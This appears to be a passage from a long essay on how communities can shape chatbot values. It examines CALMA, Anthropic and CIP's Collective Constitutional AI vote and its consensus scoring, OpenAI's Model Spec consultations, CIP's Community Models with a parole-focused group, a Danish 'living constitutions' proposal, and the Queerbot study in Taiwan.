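The students produced six axes and the Indian group eleven. Both lists include sources, empathy and how difficult an answer is to read. The students also included how readily the chatbot admits what it doesn't know. Some of this overlaps with STELA's rules on citations and humility, so people may ask for these things whatever the method. The Indian group's "schools of thought" axis is more distinctive, because it treats every historical answer as coming from some interpretive tradition and would let a teacher switch between traditions. One participant thought students needed to know "what ideology a certain interpretation is coming from". STELA's participants had asked for links to authoritative sources, but this group also wanted to know the political leanings and power behind a source.

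CALMA was a pilot, and its participants were not chosen for having experienced marginalization. Raman (2024) called the process "community-aligned" in an earlier thesis on the project, *Empowering Community-Driven Determination of Values for Language Models*. The 2025 paper calls it "context-aligned", and Soni and colleagues say that nobody should treat the results as the preferences of any community. Men were overrepresented in both groups. Only six students and twelve Indian participants joined the final discussions, and the Indian group lost time to technical problems. Some of its members said they ran out of time to reach consensus, and others blamed their own inflexibility.

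The researchers still had some influence. Early participants used labels such as "summary" and "introduction", and moved on to values only after the researchers changed the training. Before the discussion, the researchers also arranged the labels on a digital board by similarity of meaning, which may have encouraged participants to combine some labels rather than others.

A remark like the one about Black schools would have been more likely to survive in CALMA. The speaker could have labelled the chatbot's answer, argued for the label in the discussion and attached the answer to the definition as an example. The students' axis of "cultural context" comes fairly close to the remark, because it covers whether an answer shows how events affected different groups. But an axis doesn't specify how much an answer should tell users about what a state did to its Black pupils. One participant found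 it hard to keep politics out of the exercise, because values become apparent through "where we stand along the dimension". Someone will have to choose a position on every axis before a model can be trained on a group's preferences. Soni and colleagues leave that training to future work, and suggest asking people from the same demographic group to compare the trained model with an ordinary one.

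## Collective Constitutional AI: what a population-wide vote does to minority claims

STELA and CALMA each brought together a few dozen people to discuss a chatbot's answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research group that tests ways to give the public a say over technology, asked about a thousand Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic then trained a small model on the winning rules. These participants were not chosen for knowledge the developers lacked, and a minority's claim could succeed only if nearly everyone else voted for it too, so the experiment is a useful contrast with STELA and CALMA.

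*Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the two organizations considered recruiting through groups such as Black in AI and LatinX in AI, but settled on a representative sample as a reasonable and manageable first step. It also cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that AI should follow principles that people widely regard as fair, chosen by a procedure that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. His argument supports the design, since every participant had the same right to propose and vote.

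### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The 1,002 participants resembled the US adult population in age, gender, income and geography. The researchers relied on a survey company's demographic data, which didn't cover race, so nobody can tell from the results how many Black or Latino people took part or how they voted.

The researchers also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants had to have discussed it with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In a pilot without this filter, participants had submitted confused and off-topic statements. The researchers assumed the filter wouldn't bias the sample much because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but many of those people probably hadn't read about generative AI and discussed it recently enough to qualify.

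Participants voted on Polis, an online platform founded in 2014 and best known for its use by Taiwan's government. They read short statements one at a time and chose "agree", "disagree" or "pass", but couldn't reply to each other. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026), a critical study of the platform, quotes its co-founder Colin Megill on the advantage of this: without replies, "it gets you a matrix", a table of people and votes that software can analyse. The disadvantage is that when others disagree with someone's statement, she never learns why and can't explain what she meant. Lin Farley's discussion group could hardly have arrived at the idea of sexual harassment without being able to reply to one another.

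The researchers supplied 21 "seed" statements as examples. After 30 votes, participants could add their own statements. They contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. CIP moderated the statements under criteria set in advance and kept 275, removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and demands that a constitution can't meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity. It reworded some statements so it could keep them. For example, "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users". The new version is narrower, because the original could also have meant that the AI shouldn't help one person harass another.

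If the votes had been spread evenly over the 275 statements, each would have received about 139. A community that makes up one per cent of the sample would have cast one or two of those votes.

The researchers then ranked the statements by a consensus score. Anthropic's own constitution at the time had 58 principles, in which they counted 95 distinct ideas, so they went down the public's list until they had 95 ideas too. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. The cut-off reflects the length of Anthropic's document, not a judgement about how much agreement is enough. The researchers worried that a constitution of a very different length might upset the training, which they had not adapted. They mention that they could instead have kept every statement and let its score decide how often the training used it, which would have given unpopular claims a little influence instead of none.

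Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that…", which left 75 principles. They don't report asking participants to check the result. Readers can't always check it from the paper either, because its table of merged statements lists two requests for clarifying questions as the source of a principle on accepting people of different races, religions and sexual orientations. This looks like a copying error, and the original statements should still be in the data the researchers released.

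### How group-aware consensus works

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by their votes alone. It records "agree" as 1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0, and compresses each person's votes into a position on a two-dimensional map. A clustering algorithm then groups people who are close together. In this case it found two groups, of 708 and 386 people. (These add up to more than 1,002, apparently because the counts include people whom the team later removed as invalid.)

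The group-aware consensus score of a statement *s* is the product of the rates of agreement in each group:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

If 90% of one group and 20% of the other agree, the statement scores only 0.18. "Collective Constitutional AI" uses this measure to protect against the "tyranny of the majority", so that a large group can't get a statement adopted over a smaller group's objections. A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

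An opinion group isn't a social group, however, and members of an ethnic minority may be scattered across both. Suppose they make up 8% of each group. All of them agree with a statement, and so do 60% of everyone else. Each group then agrees at a rate of

0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × 0.60 = 0.632,

and the score is 0.632 × 0.632, or about 0.40. The statement fails, although the whole minority and most other people want it. The table compares this invented case with some others.

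| Where the minority is | How the minority votes | Others who agree | Agreement by group | Score | Reaches 0.723? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% of each of two groups | All agree | 60% | 0.632, 0.632 | 0.40 | No |
| 8% of each of two groups | All agree | 84% | 0.853, 0.853 | 0.73 | Yes |
| 8% of each of two groups | All disagree | 95% | 0.874, 0.874 | 0.76 | Yes |
| A third group of its own | All agree | 60% | 0.60, 0.60, 1 | 0.36 | No |
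| A third group of its own | All disagree | 95% | 0.95, 0.95, 0 | 0 | No |

When the minority is scattered across groups, a rule that all its members reject can still pass. If they voted distinctively enough for the software to make them a separate group, they could block that rule. But they still could not get their own statement adopted, and its score would fall slightly because their votes would no longer raise the other groups' rates of agreement.

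So at best this scoring gives a minority a veto over other people's rules. That does little for a community whose complaint is that the rules lack a concept it needs. The scoring is less of an obstacle within a single community, as in the Community Models project, where voters are more likely to know the concept already.

### The statements that failed

Two of the statements put to the vote directly concerned marginalized people, and neither is in the constitution. According to the online outlet Democracy Technologies, 56% voted for and 25% against "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities", while 58% voted for and 27% against a statement that the AI should correct past injustices and systemic biases when it makes decisions.

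Democracy Technologies attributes this to a clear divide between the two opinion groups, but the statements would have failed even without it. If both groups had supported the first statement equally, at 56%, it would have scored only 0.31. Assuming each group cast votes in proportion to its size, neither statement could have scored above 0.37 however its support was distributed, and any statement needed at least 82% support overall to reach 0.723. Both statements had more than twice as many supporters as opponents, so an ordinary majority vote would have adopted them.

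It is less clear that marginalized people lost something they had asked for. The researchers wrote both statements as seeds and tagged them in advance as potentially controversial. Neither contains a concept that belongs to any particular community. Some members of marginalized groups may also have voted against them. Under STELA's rules, which came from four such groups, the chatbot should not show a preference for people because of their group, and that is hard to reconcile with prioritizing some communities' needs. Nobody can check how marginalized racial groups voted, because the researchers had no data on race. They also chose not to break down the votes by the demographic data they did have, partly for privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for any group, though they acknowledge that a breakdown might help ensure that marginalized voices are represented.

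The cut-off also excluded contested claims from other viewpoints. The public constitution has no principle that puts individual liberty above collective welfare or that protects free speech even when it is offensive. A participant's statement that AI should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion also failed because it lacked overall support.

Many of the statements that passed were vague. The 75 principles include instructions to choose the response that "has the most good qualities", that is "most worthwhile" or that is "most acceptable". People with opposite ideas of what is acceptable can all vote for "most acceptable". Connor argues that Polis produces "illusions of consensus" because it treats agreement as a pattern in the votes, not as something people reach by talking. She reports that the leader of a Dutch civic association gave up on Polis after one trial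 because he could see no connection between the statements it had identified as consensus. "Illusion" is too strong for some of the principles, since the participants surely agreed in opposing torture. It fits "most acceptable" better, because the model that applies this principle in training has to determine what counts as acceptable.

On some points, Anthropic's staff paid more attention to minorities than the public did. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the company's 58 principles next to the public's. Four of the company's principles are about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less industrialized cultures. Another mentions "microaggressions", a term that the Black psychiatrist Chester Pierce introduced in 1970 for small, everyday racial slights. The public's list has nothing equivalent, although the researchers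 had seeded the vote with a statement about respecting non-Western perspectives. Public authorship alone does not bring a constitution closer to marginalized people's concepts.

### The statements that passed

One principle that did pass favours the response that shows the most understanding of disabled people and adapts best to their needs. Anthropic's constitution had no equivalent, and none of the seed statements mentioned disability. The principle came from three similar statements by participants, which the researchers merged. It is therefore good evidence that an open vote can bring in something the developers had overlooked.

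However, the principle contains little of what disabled people know, so it doesn't equip others to draw the same conclusions. Someone asked to pick the response "most understanding" of disabled people might well prefer one that praised a blind woman for making coffee, though some of Smith and colleagues' disabled readers found that praise ableist.

Sexual harassment is also on the public's list, and this principle does contain a concept that came from a disadvantaged group. Carmita Wood had no name for it in 1974, but by 2023 the idea was familiar enough that more than four in five Americans in the sample supported a statement based on it. The final wording even leaves the judgement to the person on the receiving end, by favouring the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". But the term took decades to become this widely known, and Wood needed the concept when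 almost nobody had it. A population-wide vote can adopt a community's concept once most people have learned it.

The researchers also had more influence on the list than they suggest. They think the seed statements made no material difference, because only the earliest voters were likely to see them. Yet nine of the 21 seeds appear in the final principles in nearly the same words, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. Some would probably have been included anyway, since participants submitted similar statements about honesty and harm. Still, the researchers found that about half the ideas in the public constitution and Anthropic's overlapped, and some of that overlap came from Anthropic's text.

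The public's principles put more weight on objectivity and impartiality than Anthropic's did. STELA's participants also wanted these qualities, and Bergman and colleagues tentatively linked that wish to epistemic injustice, but their study had no comparison group. The public sample is a rough substitute for one, because the two studies asked for rules in different ways, but it suggests that the wish for an impartial chatbot is common among Americans in general.

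### What the trained model showed

Anthropic trained two models in the same way, except that one used the public's constitution and the other used Anthropic's own. Both were the size of Claude Instant, its small model at the time. They scored within half a percentage point of each other on tests of language understanding and mathematics. People who compared their answers rated the two models about equally helpful and the one trained on Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless. The difference in harmlessness was barely statistically significant. On the usual reading of such ratings, it means that model would win about 53% of comparisons.

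The clearest difference was in bias. The researchers measured it with BBQ, a test with questions about short scenes that don't contain the answer. One might describe a wheelchair user and another applicant at a job interview and ask which was less qualified. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model that names the wheelchair user is relying on a stereotype. The public's model had lower bias scores on all nine social dimensions tested, with the largest improvements for disability and physical appearance. The researchers call the overall difference "clear but small".

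The researchers suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain the result for disability, but this doesn't explain the result for physical appearance, which none of the 75 principles mentions. Because the training applied one principle at a time, the disability principle would have decided only about one comparison in 75 if each principle came up equally often. Both models were also trained on the same prompts, which the researchers later concluded was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of them. A simpler explanation is that the public's model became less willing to guess. Several of its principles favour facts over opinion, and one discourages giving information without high confidence. A model that more often answered that the text didn't give enough information would have lower bias scores on all nine dimensions.

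A model could get a perfect BBQ score without having acquired a community's concepts. BBQ's designers decided in advance which groups and stereotypes to include, and a model can pass by declining to judge. The Chicago annotators needed a reader who could tell a boast about a dead rival from a remark about marijuana, and Das and colleagues' Hindu contributors wanted readers to understand why an idol matters to a worshipper, but neither kind of understanding would affect a BBQ score.

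The researchers had no direct way to measure whether the model followed its constitution. Their examples of changed behaviour come from prompts they wrote to bring out differences. When asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model declined, in line with a principle that favours the "least scary" response, while the other model told one. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to take a position.

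On questions from political opinion surveys, the public model's answers were slightly less like those of Americans across the political spectrum than the other model's were. "Collective Constitutional AI" suggests this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. Participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which wouldn't answer a survey as they would. Such a model may be less likely to repeat the majority's opinion of a minority, but also less likely to state plainly that a public institution wronged that minority if other people dispute it.

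### Public consultations since 2023

CIP called the experiment a success and hoped that communities around the world would use similar methods to train models for their own needs. Anthropic never released the experiment's model to the public, but in March 2024 its model card for Claude 3 reported that the company had added a principle on respect for disability rights, taken from this research. Anthropic singled out a claim on behalf of a minority from everything the public had proposed. It made that choice alone, without giving participants a say in which of their other principles it left out.

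OpenAI has consulted the public about its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports the results of a fuller exercise. In that exercise, about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked four answers to each of several prompts that OpenAI had chosen. They did not review the Model Spec itself. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to its reading of the Spec, and agreed with participants about 80% of the time. The largest disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

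Where participants disagreed with the Spec, OpenAI's researchers drafted changes to it, some by hand and some with an AI model. Internal reviewers adopted some of these changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. They worried, among other things, that more permissive rules could enable mass manipulation, a risk participants had no reason to consider when judging single answers.

In one respect, this process was better suited than Polis to picking up an unfamiliar concept. Participants explained their rankings, in their own language if they preferred, and could write their own criteria for a good answer. After reading one set of explanations, a researcher inferred that people wanted the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference that the automated method had missed and that a vote of agree, disagree or pass would not have conveyed.

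But OpenAI concentrated on "preferences that were shared across the crowd" and left disagreements among participants for later research. If only a handful of people had a concept, their explanations might be in the data without changing the Spec. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether its proposed changes matched what they had meant. It did publish the data, so other researchers can look for minority views that it passed over.

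In March 2026, OpenAI still said it was investing in such consultations (*Our approach to the Model Spec*). In October 2026, it reorganized the Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent listed first (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a constitution. *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026) puts it at 84 pages and describes it as an attempt to instil good judgement. Joe Carlsmith and other Anthropic employees wrote at least part of it, according to *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (Carlsmith, 2026). The company also asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback. It is unclear whether the 2023 vote, or any marginalized community, influenced the text. An expert can presumably explain a community's concept at greater length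 than a Polis statement allows, but Anthropic chose which experts to ask.

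## Community Models: small groups write their own constitutions

After the 2023 vote, CIP built a web tool that lets any group write a constitution for its own chatbot. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models*, the organization explains how the tool works. Members propose principles and vote on one another's proposals in Polis, and the software keeps those with a high group-aware consensus score. A language model then handles each user's question in four steps:

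1. It compares the question with the group's constitution.
2. It drafts an answer.
3. It checks the draft against the principles.
4. It revises the draft before the user sees it.

All of this happens while the chatbot is answering, so a group can change a principle without retraining a model. CIP's executive director, Divya Siddarth, told the podcast Computer Says Maybe that the project fine-tuned open models, so it may have tried both methods. The drawback is that the model gets only the words of the constitution from the community and has to interpret them itself. A principle that mentions a condition in passing is no use if the model couldn't explain what the condition is.

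### Three groups

CIP reports on three of the groups that used the tool. Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy wanted a chatbot fluent in Sinhala, Tamil and English. Their constitution stressed knowledge of local government, data protection in line with Sri Lankan law, and explanations with local examples. A network of Nigerian social media influencers wanted help with privacy, misinformation and cultural respect. Under their constitution, the chatbot should suggest local solutions before outside intervention and respect Nigeria's diverse cultural and religious norms. The second rule gives the chatbot little guidance when those norms conflict.

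The Second Life Project is the clearest test of whether a community can supply concepts that a chatbot's answers leave out. It began in San Francisco as a weekly game of Dungeons & Dragons for people who had been released from prison and had nowhere to play. MIT Solve's *The Second Life Project*, a funding application from the COVID-19 pandemic, describes shared houses where people released from life sentences live with people who have never been to prison. The wider community had about 150 members. About 50 had been in prison, and almost all of those were still on parole.

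Their constitution called for "trauma-informed approaches for post-incarceration syndrome", awareness of how parole officers work, and contacting a lawyer before a parole officer. The addiction specialist Terence Gorski coined the syndrome's name in 2001, according to GBH's *why people leave prison more broken than when they entered* (2023). He used it for a combination of post-traumatic stress, institutionalization, antisocial personality traits, social sensory deprivation and substance use. Prisoners and reform groups widely use the term, but the American Psychiatric Association doesn't recognize it. As a result, people leave prison undiagnosed and untreated, according to a first-person account of prison violence in Inquest.

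This resembles Fricker's "midway" cases, except that the concept came from a clinician and the community adopted it. Members also may not want everyone to apply it to them. A parole agent could read "antisocial personality traits" as a warning, so a member might want a chatbot to understand the syndrome but not want it mentioned in their file.

It is hard to tell how much of the constitution came from people who had been in prison. CIP doesn't say who voted, and if the whole community did, members who had never been in prison could have outnumbered those who had. The group's published aims call its members "they", which suggests that someone else wrote the summary. Zarinah Agnew became CIP's research director in June 2024 (Collective Intelligence Project, *2024 Annual Report*, 2024). Laurenson's profile, *Contributor*, describes a house Agnew had earlier organized, where half the residents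 were formerly incarcerated. Years of friendship probably made members more willing to take part than they would have been with researchers they didn't know, but such a close intermediary can also end up speaking for them.

### Why ordinary advice can endanger people on parole

One of the group's test questions came from someone on parole for life who had been charged with drunk driving. A typical helpful answer would advise telling the parole officer honestly what happened and talking to a therapist about the drinking, but a parole officer can start the process that sends this person back to prison. One of Second Life's founding members went back to prison for violating parole after 22 years inside and one year of freedom.

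Therapists may also be a risk, since CIP reports that those who work for parole departments can pass on what their clients tell them. According to MIT Solve's page, every therapist the members had seen required some waiver of confidentiality. A California regulation and a court case make the fear plausible. Under *Parole Outpatient Clinic Services*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, a parole agent can refer someone to a parole clinic for a mental health screening at any time. In a case that reached the California Supreme Court, the trial court had ordered the disclosure of records from therapy that a man attended as a condition of parole. Prosecutors wanted to use the records in proceedings against him as a sexually violent predator.

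Not all therapy carries the same risk. In *In re Corona*, a 2008 California Court of Appeal case, a man had to attend a parole clinic as a condition of his parole, and he also saw a private therapist. The state wanted him to waive confidentiality with the private therapist too. According to the California Blog of Appeal, the court refused and thought he deserved praise for seeking extra help. "Talk to a therapist" may therefore be good or bad advice depending on whom the therapist works for, and a useful chatbot would ask who that is.

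The rule about lawyers meets Fraser's test better than most of STELA's rules, because it includes the conclusion the community wants the chatbot to draw. It still needs careful application, because parole conditions often require people to report an arrest promptly. A chatbot that said "call a lawyer first" without mentioning the deadline could get someone into trouble.

The group also wanted "a safe place to ask questions", which a chatbot may not be. Siddarth says that other members can't see a user's conversations, but those conversations don't have the legal protection of a client's conversations with a lawyer, and a court might order whoever stores them to produce them. In the funding application, the organizer proposed hiring people trained as both therapists and lawyers, so that what members told them would be covered by attorney-client privilege, which a chatbot's constitution cannot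 provide.

### Did the models lack the concept or fail to use it?

A model may lack a concept altogether and be unable to explain it even when asked. Or it may have learned the concept in training and explain it well on request, but leave it out when the user doesn't mention it.

Agnew's account of the project is closer to the first claim. Agnew said on Computer Says Maybe that "Google search won't give you this context" for the group's needs, and that community leaders supplied knowledge you can't necessarily find online. Some of what they know about particular officers, clinics and neighbourhoods surely isn't online. But the syndrome had been named more than twenty years earlier, and the court decisions about therapy on parole are public, so both were very probably in the training data of large models.

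The group's published evidence fits the second claim at least as well. The *Community Model Library*, where CIP presents the models, describes two prompts the group tried on Claude and ChatGPT: the drunk-driving question and a request for advice on reintegrating after a life sentence. Both chatbots gave "boiler plate answers" much like the parole department's. Neither prompt mentioned the syndrome or asked about the risks of confiding in a parole officer. Telling the two failures apart would require asking the same chatbots directly what post-incarceration syndrome is and why a person on parole might call a lawyer first, which CIP doesn't report doing.

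Experiments on cultural knowledge show that the second kind of failure is common. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compared English questions that stated the cultural context with questions in the local language that left it out. Models usually scored more than 10 percentage points higher when the context was explicit, and one model scored 68 points higher for Bengali. Adding a single culturally relevant word before the question closed much of the gap. The analogy with parole advice is loose, since these questions were about culture. *Location Not Found* (2026), a benchmark covering 49 locales, also tests facts, such as mains voltage and tax dates, rather than values or moral norms.

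In the same 2025 experiments, however, answers became more alike and more stereotypical when the prompt included the context. A constitution supplies the context in every conversation, so the Second Life chatbot might treat every user as traumatized and lonely, including one who just wants help with a CV.

The Sri Lankan journalists' chatbot may have lacked information about local government. Before the country's 2025 local elections, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) and Sri Lankan partners tested models on practical civic questions. CIP's *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports that most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt included local context. If the models lacked the information, a principle about knowing local government wouldn't supply it, and the journalists would have needed to add documents for the chatbot to search, as Mod-Guide's contributors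 did.

Both failures have the same effect on a person who doesn't know what to ask. Someone released from prison last week may never have heard of post-incarceration syndrome and may have no reason to distrust the therapist. That person can't ask for the missing part of the answer, just as Carmita Wood couldn't name sexual harassment. People who have been through parole can write the warning into a constitution, and the chatbot can then give it to someone who didn't ask. This is probably the best argument for a chatbot with a community-written constitution. If the model already has the concept, one sentence in the constitution may be enough.

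### Members rarely used the finished chatbots

All three groups finished their constitutions and got working chatbots, but CIP reports that members often didn't use the chatbots much. It offers several explanations. People tend to agree on abstract values such as fairness before working out what they actually need. Most people use AI alone, and they can get what they want from an ordinary chatbot by describing their situation. The project also had no clear plan for how the chatbots would reach people and become part of their routines.

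The point about abstract values fits the Nigerian group better than Second Life, whose rule about lawyers is very concrete. Second Life also started from questions that existing chatbots answered badly, an approach CIP now recommends to other groups. CIP doesn't report usage by group, so outsiders can't check whether the more concrete constitution attracted more use.

The explanation about individual prompting holds only if users know what to type. Agnew said on the podcast that skill at prompting is one of the "giant asymmetries" between people. The group that wrote the Second Life constitution already knew to call a lawyer first, so they had the least to gain from a chatbot that gave this advice. Their low use of it is therefore weak evidence about whether it would help people who have just left prison. Reaching those people depends on how the chatbot is distributed and whether they would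 trust it.

CIP concludes that collective rules matter most where an institution runs the system and no individual can change how it behaves. Its examples are a school district's AI tutor, a hospital's triage system and a court's case-management software. This is a sensible inference, since patients can't change how a triage system ranks them by writing their own prompts. But CIP describes no trial in such an institution, so the conclusion rests mainly on the disappointing use of personal chatbots.

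For people on parole, the institution would often be the parole department. If the department ran a chatbot, it would have to agree to let the chatbot send people to a lawyer before their parole agent. The community's rule would do far more good there than on a website few people visit, but the department would have an obvious reason to refuse it. Like Kay and colleagues' remedy, moving community models into institutions depends on the goodwill of those in charge.

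CIP also did not measure the most useful outcomes. It doesn't report the number of participants or users, or compare answers with and without each constitution. Nor does it report whether the Second Life chatbot reliably put lawyers first, whether members found its answers better than ChatGPT's, or whether anyone acted on them. A chatbot's inclusion in the library proves little, because the library also includes chatbots based on quotations from the film directors Werner Herzog and David Lynch.

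CIP claims that the groups' input was essential in finding needs that outside experts would probably have missed, such as the rule about lawyers. AI researchers might well have missed that rule, but a criminal defence lawyer would probably have suggested it quickly, and Second Life's organizer had friends who were parole attorneys.

The groups could at least change their rules. The Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP) *Community Model Library* lists the third version of the Second Life model and the second versions of the other two. CIP doesn't say who made the changes or whether a group can take its model down. Because the code is open, a group with technical help could run its own copy.

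### Recording disagreement in the constitution

Small groups have minorities too. Some Second Life members went to prison before today's ideas about gender were common, and they wanted to ask about pronouns without offending anyone. The organizer also hoped to work with formerly incarcerated trans people, who might want different rules for such conversations. If the two groups proposed conflicting principles, a score that requires agreement across opinion groups could easily remove both sets of principles.

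*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping such disagreements in the constitutions of national AI models, using Denmark as its example. A committee of developers and citizens would give each provision one of three statuses. A provision is settled if deliberation produces a text to which nobody has a material objection. It is underdetermined if the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open until the model is in use, for instance because the answer depends on which country's law applies.

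A provision is contested if people still disagree in good faith after deliberation. The constitution then contains a main version and one or more minority versions, with a note of who proposed each and why. All versions have equal standing, and the same committee drafts them, so that the minority's text isn't worse written. The committee reviews contested provisions regularly and can make a minority version the main one. Anyone can propose contested status, but the proposer has to show three things:

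- the disagreement would survive better information;
- it belongs to a constituency and not just to individuals;
- it concerns values and not facts that evidence could settle.

This would preserve more than a consensus rule does. It could have recorded the statement about prioritizing marginalized communities, which the 2023 vote left out despite majority support. People could also use a record of losing positions to see whether the same community lost every time, which Beltoft and colleagues rightly treat as a sign of capture. But the 2023 statement might not have qualified, because without data on race nobody could have shown that the disagreement followed racial lines.

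The three conditions are hardest to meet for the interpretations most at risk of hermeneutical injustice. The women in Lin Farley's group would have looked like a few unhappy individuals before they met. A committee could treat post-incarceration syndrome as a factual question and defer to the psychiatrists who don't recognize it. A community would also have to make itself understood to the committee before the committee would record that others didn't understand it, which is the gatekeeping Clanchy objects to, at an earlier stage.

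Beltoft and colleagues have tested the process only in a simulation, with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. When 55% or fewer of the citizens pushed harmful provisions, no more than a tenth of the adopted provisions were harmful in at least 95% of runs. But the simulation assumes that the developers, who hold half the seats, never act in bad faith, and it includes no separate communities. Even with no bad actors, the committee granted only 82% of the genuine claims of dissent, because it couldn't keep up with the queue.

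The simulation also assumes that each honest committee member independently recognizes genuine dissent 90% of the time. With 50 such members, at least half will almost always get it right. If most of them lacked the minority's concept, and each recognized the dissent only 40% of the time, the chance that at least half would vote to record it would be about 10%. The simulation shows that the process can withstand a good deal of sabotage by citizens, but it does not model a well-meaning committee whose members share a blind spot.

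A recorded minority version might also have no effect on what users see. Beltoft and colleagues leave the model's behaviour to those who train and deploy it, but suggest that the model could present the range of reasonable views, follow the main version unless someone selects another, or refer the matter to a human. A list of views is little help to a man who has to decide tonight whom to call. If the main version is the default, the minority's version could end up appearing only when users know to ask for it, like post-incarceration syndrome in the answers from Claude and ChatGPT.

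The option to select another version is the most promising for a group like Second Life. An organization that helps people leaving prison could switch everyone it serves to the version written by former prisoners, even people who have never heard of that version. The community would then need to persuade only one sympathetic organization, which is much easier than persuading a whole country or a parole department.

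## LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan and restorative justice practitioners: communities as interpreters and evaluators

Communities can do more than write a chatbot's rules. LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan helped researchers design Queerbot, a chatbot that helps its users interpret hostile posts and their own identities. In the United States, restorative and transformative justice practitioners worked with researchers on a test to judge the answers of language models that other people built.

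### What hermeneutical autonomy means

*Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* defines hermeneutical autonomy as a person's ability to govern the terms and concepts that they and others use to describe their experience. According to the paper, everyone has a right to choose their own labels and refuse ones that don't fit, so researchers should start from a community's vocabulary rather than their own.

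*Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in two ways. Early in the paper it means being able to "leverage" the resources needed to describe one's experience, and later it means being able to "determine, govern, and apply" them. A chatbot that gives someone a useful word may provide the first kind of autonomy, but the second also requires some control over which words the chatbot offers. The original definition also includes the words other people use, which a private conversation with a chatbot can't change.

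Taiwan legalized same-sex marriage in May 2019, six months after majorities voted in referendums against LGBTQ-inclusive teaching and against recognizing same-sex marriage in the Civil Code. For the first stage of the study, Chen and colleagues interviewed ten LGBTQ+ people in their early twenties about social media. One woman had noticed feelings for female classmates in elementary school but had no word for them until she found anonymous lesbian chat apps, where everyone began by asking, "Which category are you?" An asexual participant already had the words, but could hardly find a supportive comment outside asexual circles and was tired of giving hostile strangers "free lessons".

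The interviews mostly describe a lack of uptake rather than a missing concept. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was finding and using supportive ideas at the moment someone needed them, such as in the middle of a hostile thread. They designed Queerbot to help with that difficulty, so the study only indirectly tests whether a tool can help people form a concept.

### How Queerbot works

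Eight people, two of whom had also been interviewed, took part in design workshops in July 2025. The researchers gave them ten scenarios, such as struggling to interpret discomfort felt on social media. They chose design goals and sketched solutions. The participants wanted to tell the chatbot about themselves in ordinary sentences instead of filling in forms, and to see and edit what it had recorded about them. Some wanted an "ally bot" to take over repetitive arguments.

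Queerbot runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and, like Mod-Guide, searches a collection of documents before it answers. The collection includes gender theory, articles by local LGBTQ+ people, and books, films and online communities that participants had found meaningful. It has four modes:

- In getting-to-know-you mode, it asks about the user's experiences and views.
- In support mode, it responds to hurtful posts with reassurance and with similar experiences that other users have agreed to share.
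- In discussion mode, it explains an issue with the help of theory and community writing.
- In ally mode, it drafts several possible replies to a hostile or thoughtless post.

Eleven other people, aged 19 to 31, tried Queerbot in five workshops, using real posts with the names changed. In one post, a man whose fiancée had come out as asexual asked whether this was just an excuse for not being attracted to him. One participant thought that he needed emotional support and "desperately" needed accurate information, and that it could help with both. Another was reassured to learn that somebody had already taken the path he wanted to take. A third found the chatbot's comfort "a little hollow compared to real people".

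Chen and colleagues conclude that Queerbot fosters hermeneutical autonomy. Their evidence is what participants said during a single session of about 100 minutes, led by two of the researchers. They didn't compare Queerbot with an ordinary chatbot, so it is unclear how much the community's material added to what Gemini would have produced without it. They also didn't test Queerbot in daily life, and most of the participants were university students in northern Taiwan.

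### When the chatbot suggests the word

One participant described an unpleasant encounter without mentioning misogyny, and Queerbot brought up the term. The participant welcomed this, saying, "It's like giving me a topic or an issue to explore".

Carmita Wood could have used that kind of help, but in the participant's case misogyny was already a well-known concept, and the participant may have known the word. The example shows that a chatbot can connect someone's experience to an existing concept, but not that it can help when the concept is still forming. A model trained only on text from before 1974 would probably have told Wood that her professor was flirting, and a fluent answer like that could have made it harder for her to see that she lacked a concept for her experience.

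Sharing experiences through Queerbot is closer to what happened in Lin Farley's group, because users can learn that others have been through the same thing. But they can't question one another through the chatbot, and an AI model writes the summaries they read. If someone described an experience that had no name yet, the model might summarize it in terms of a more familiar one, and other users would never see the unfamiliar part.

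The design could also reinforce the model's choice of words. After each conversation, an AI model updates Queerbot's list of facts about the user, and the whole list goes into later prompts. A user who once accepted "misogyny" as a description might find that the word keeps coming up in later conversations. Participants valued the chatbot's longer descriptions of them as an alternative to single labels, and users can see the list and delete mistakes. But this safeguard works only if they know a description is wrong. One participant warned that someone still questioning their identity can't realistically be expected to fact-check a chatbot, and such a person is the most likely to need help with a concept that is still forming. Chen and colleagues add that Queerbot could invent theories or resources and present them in a reassuring tone.

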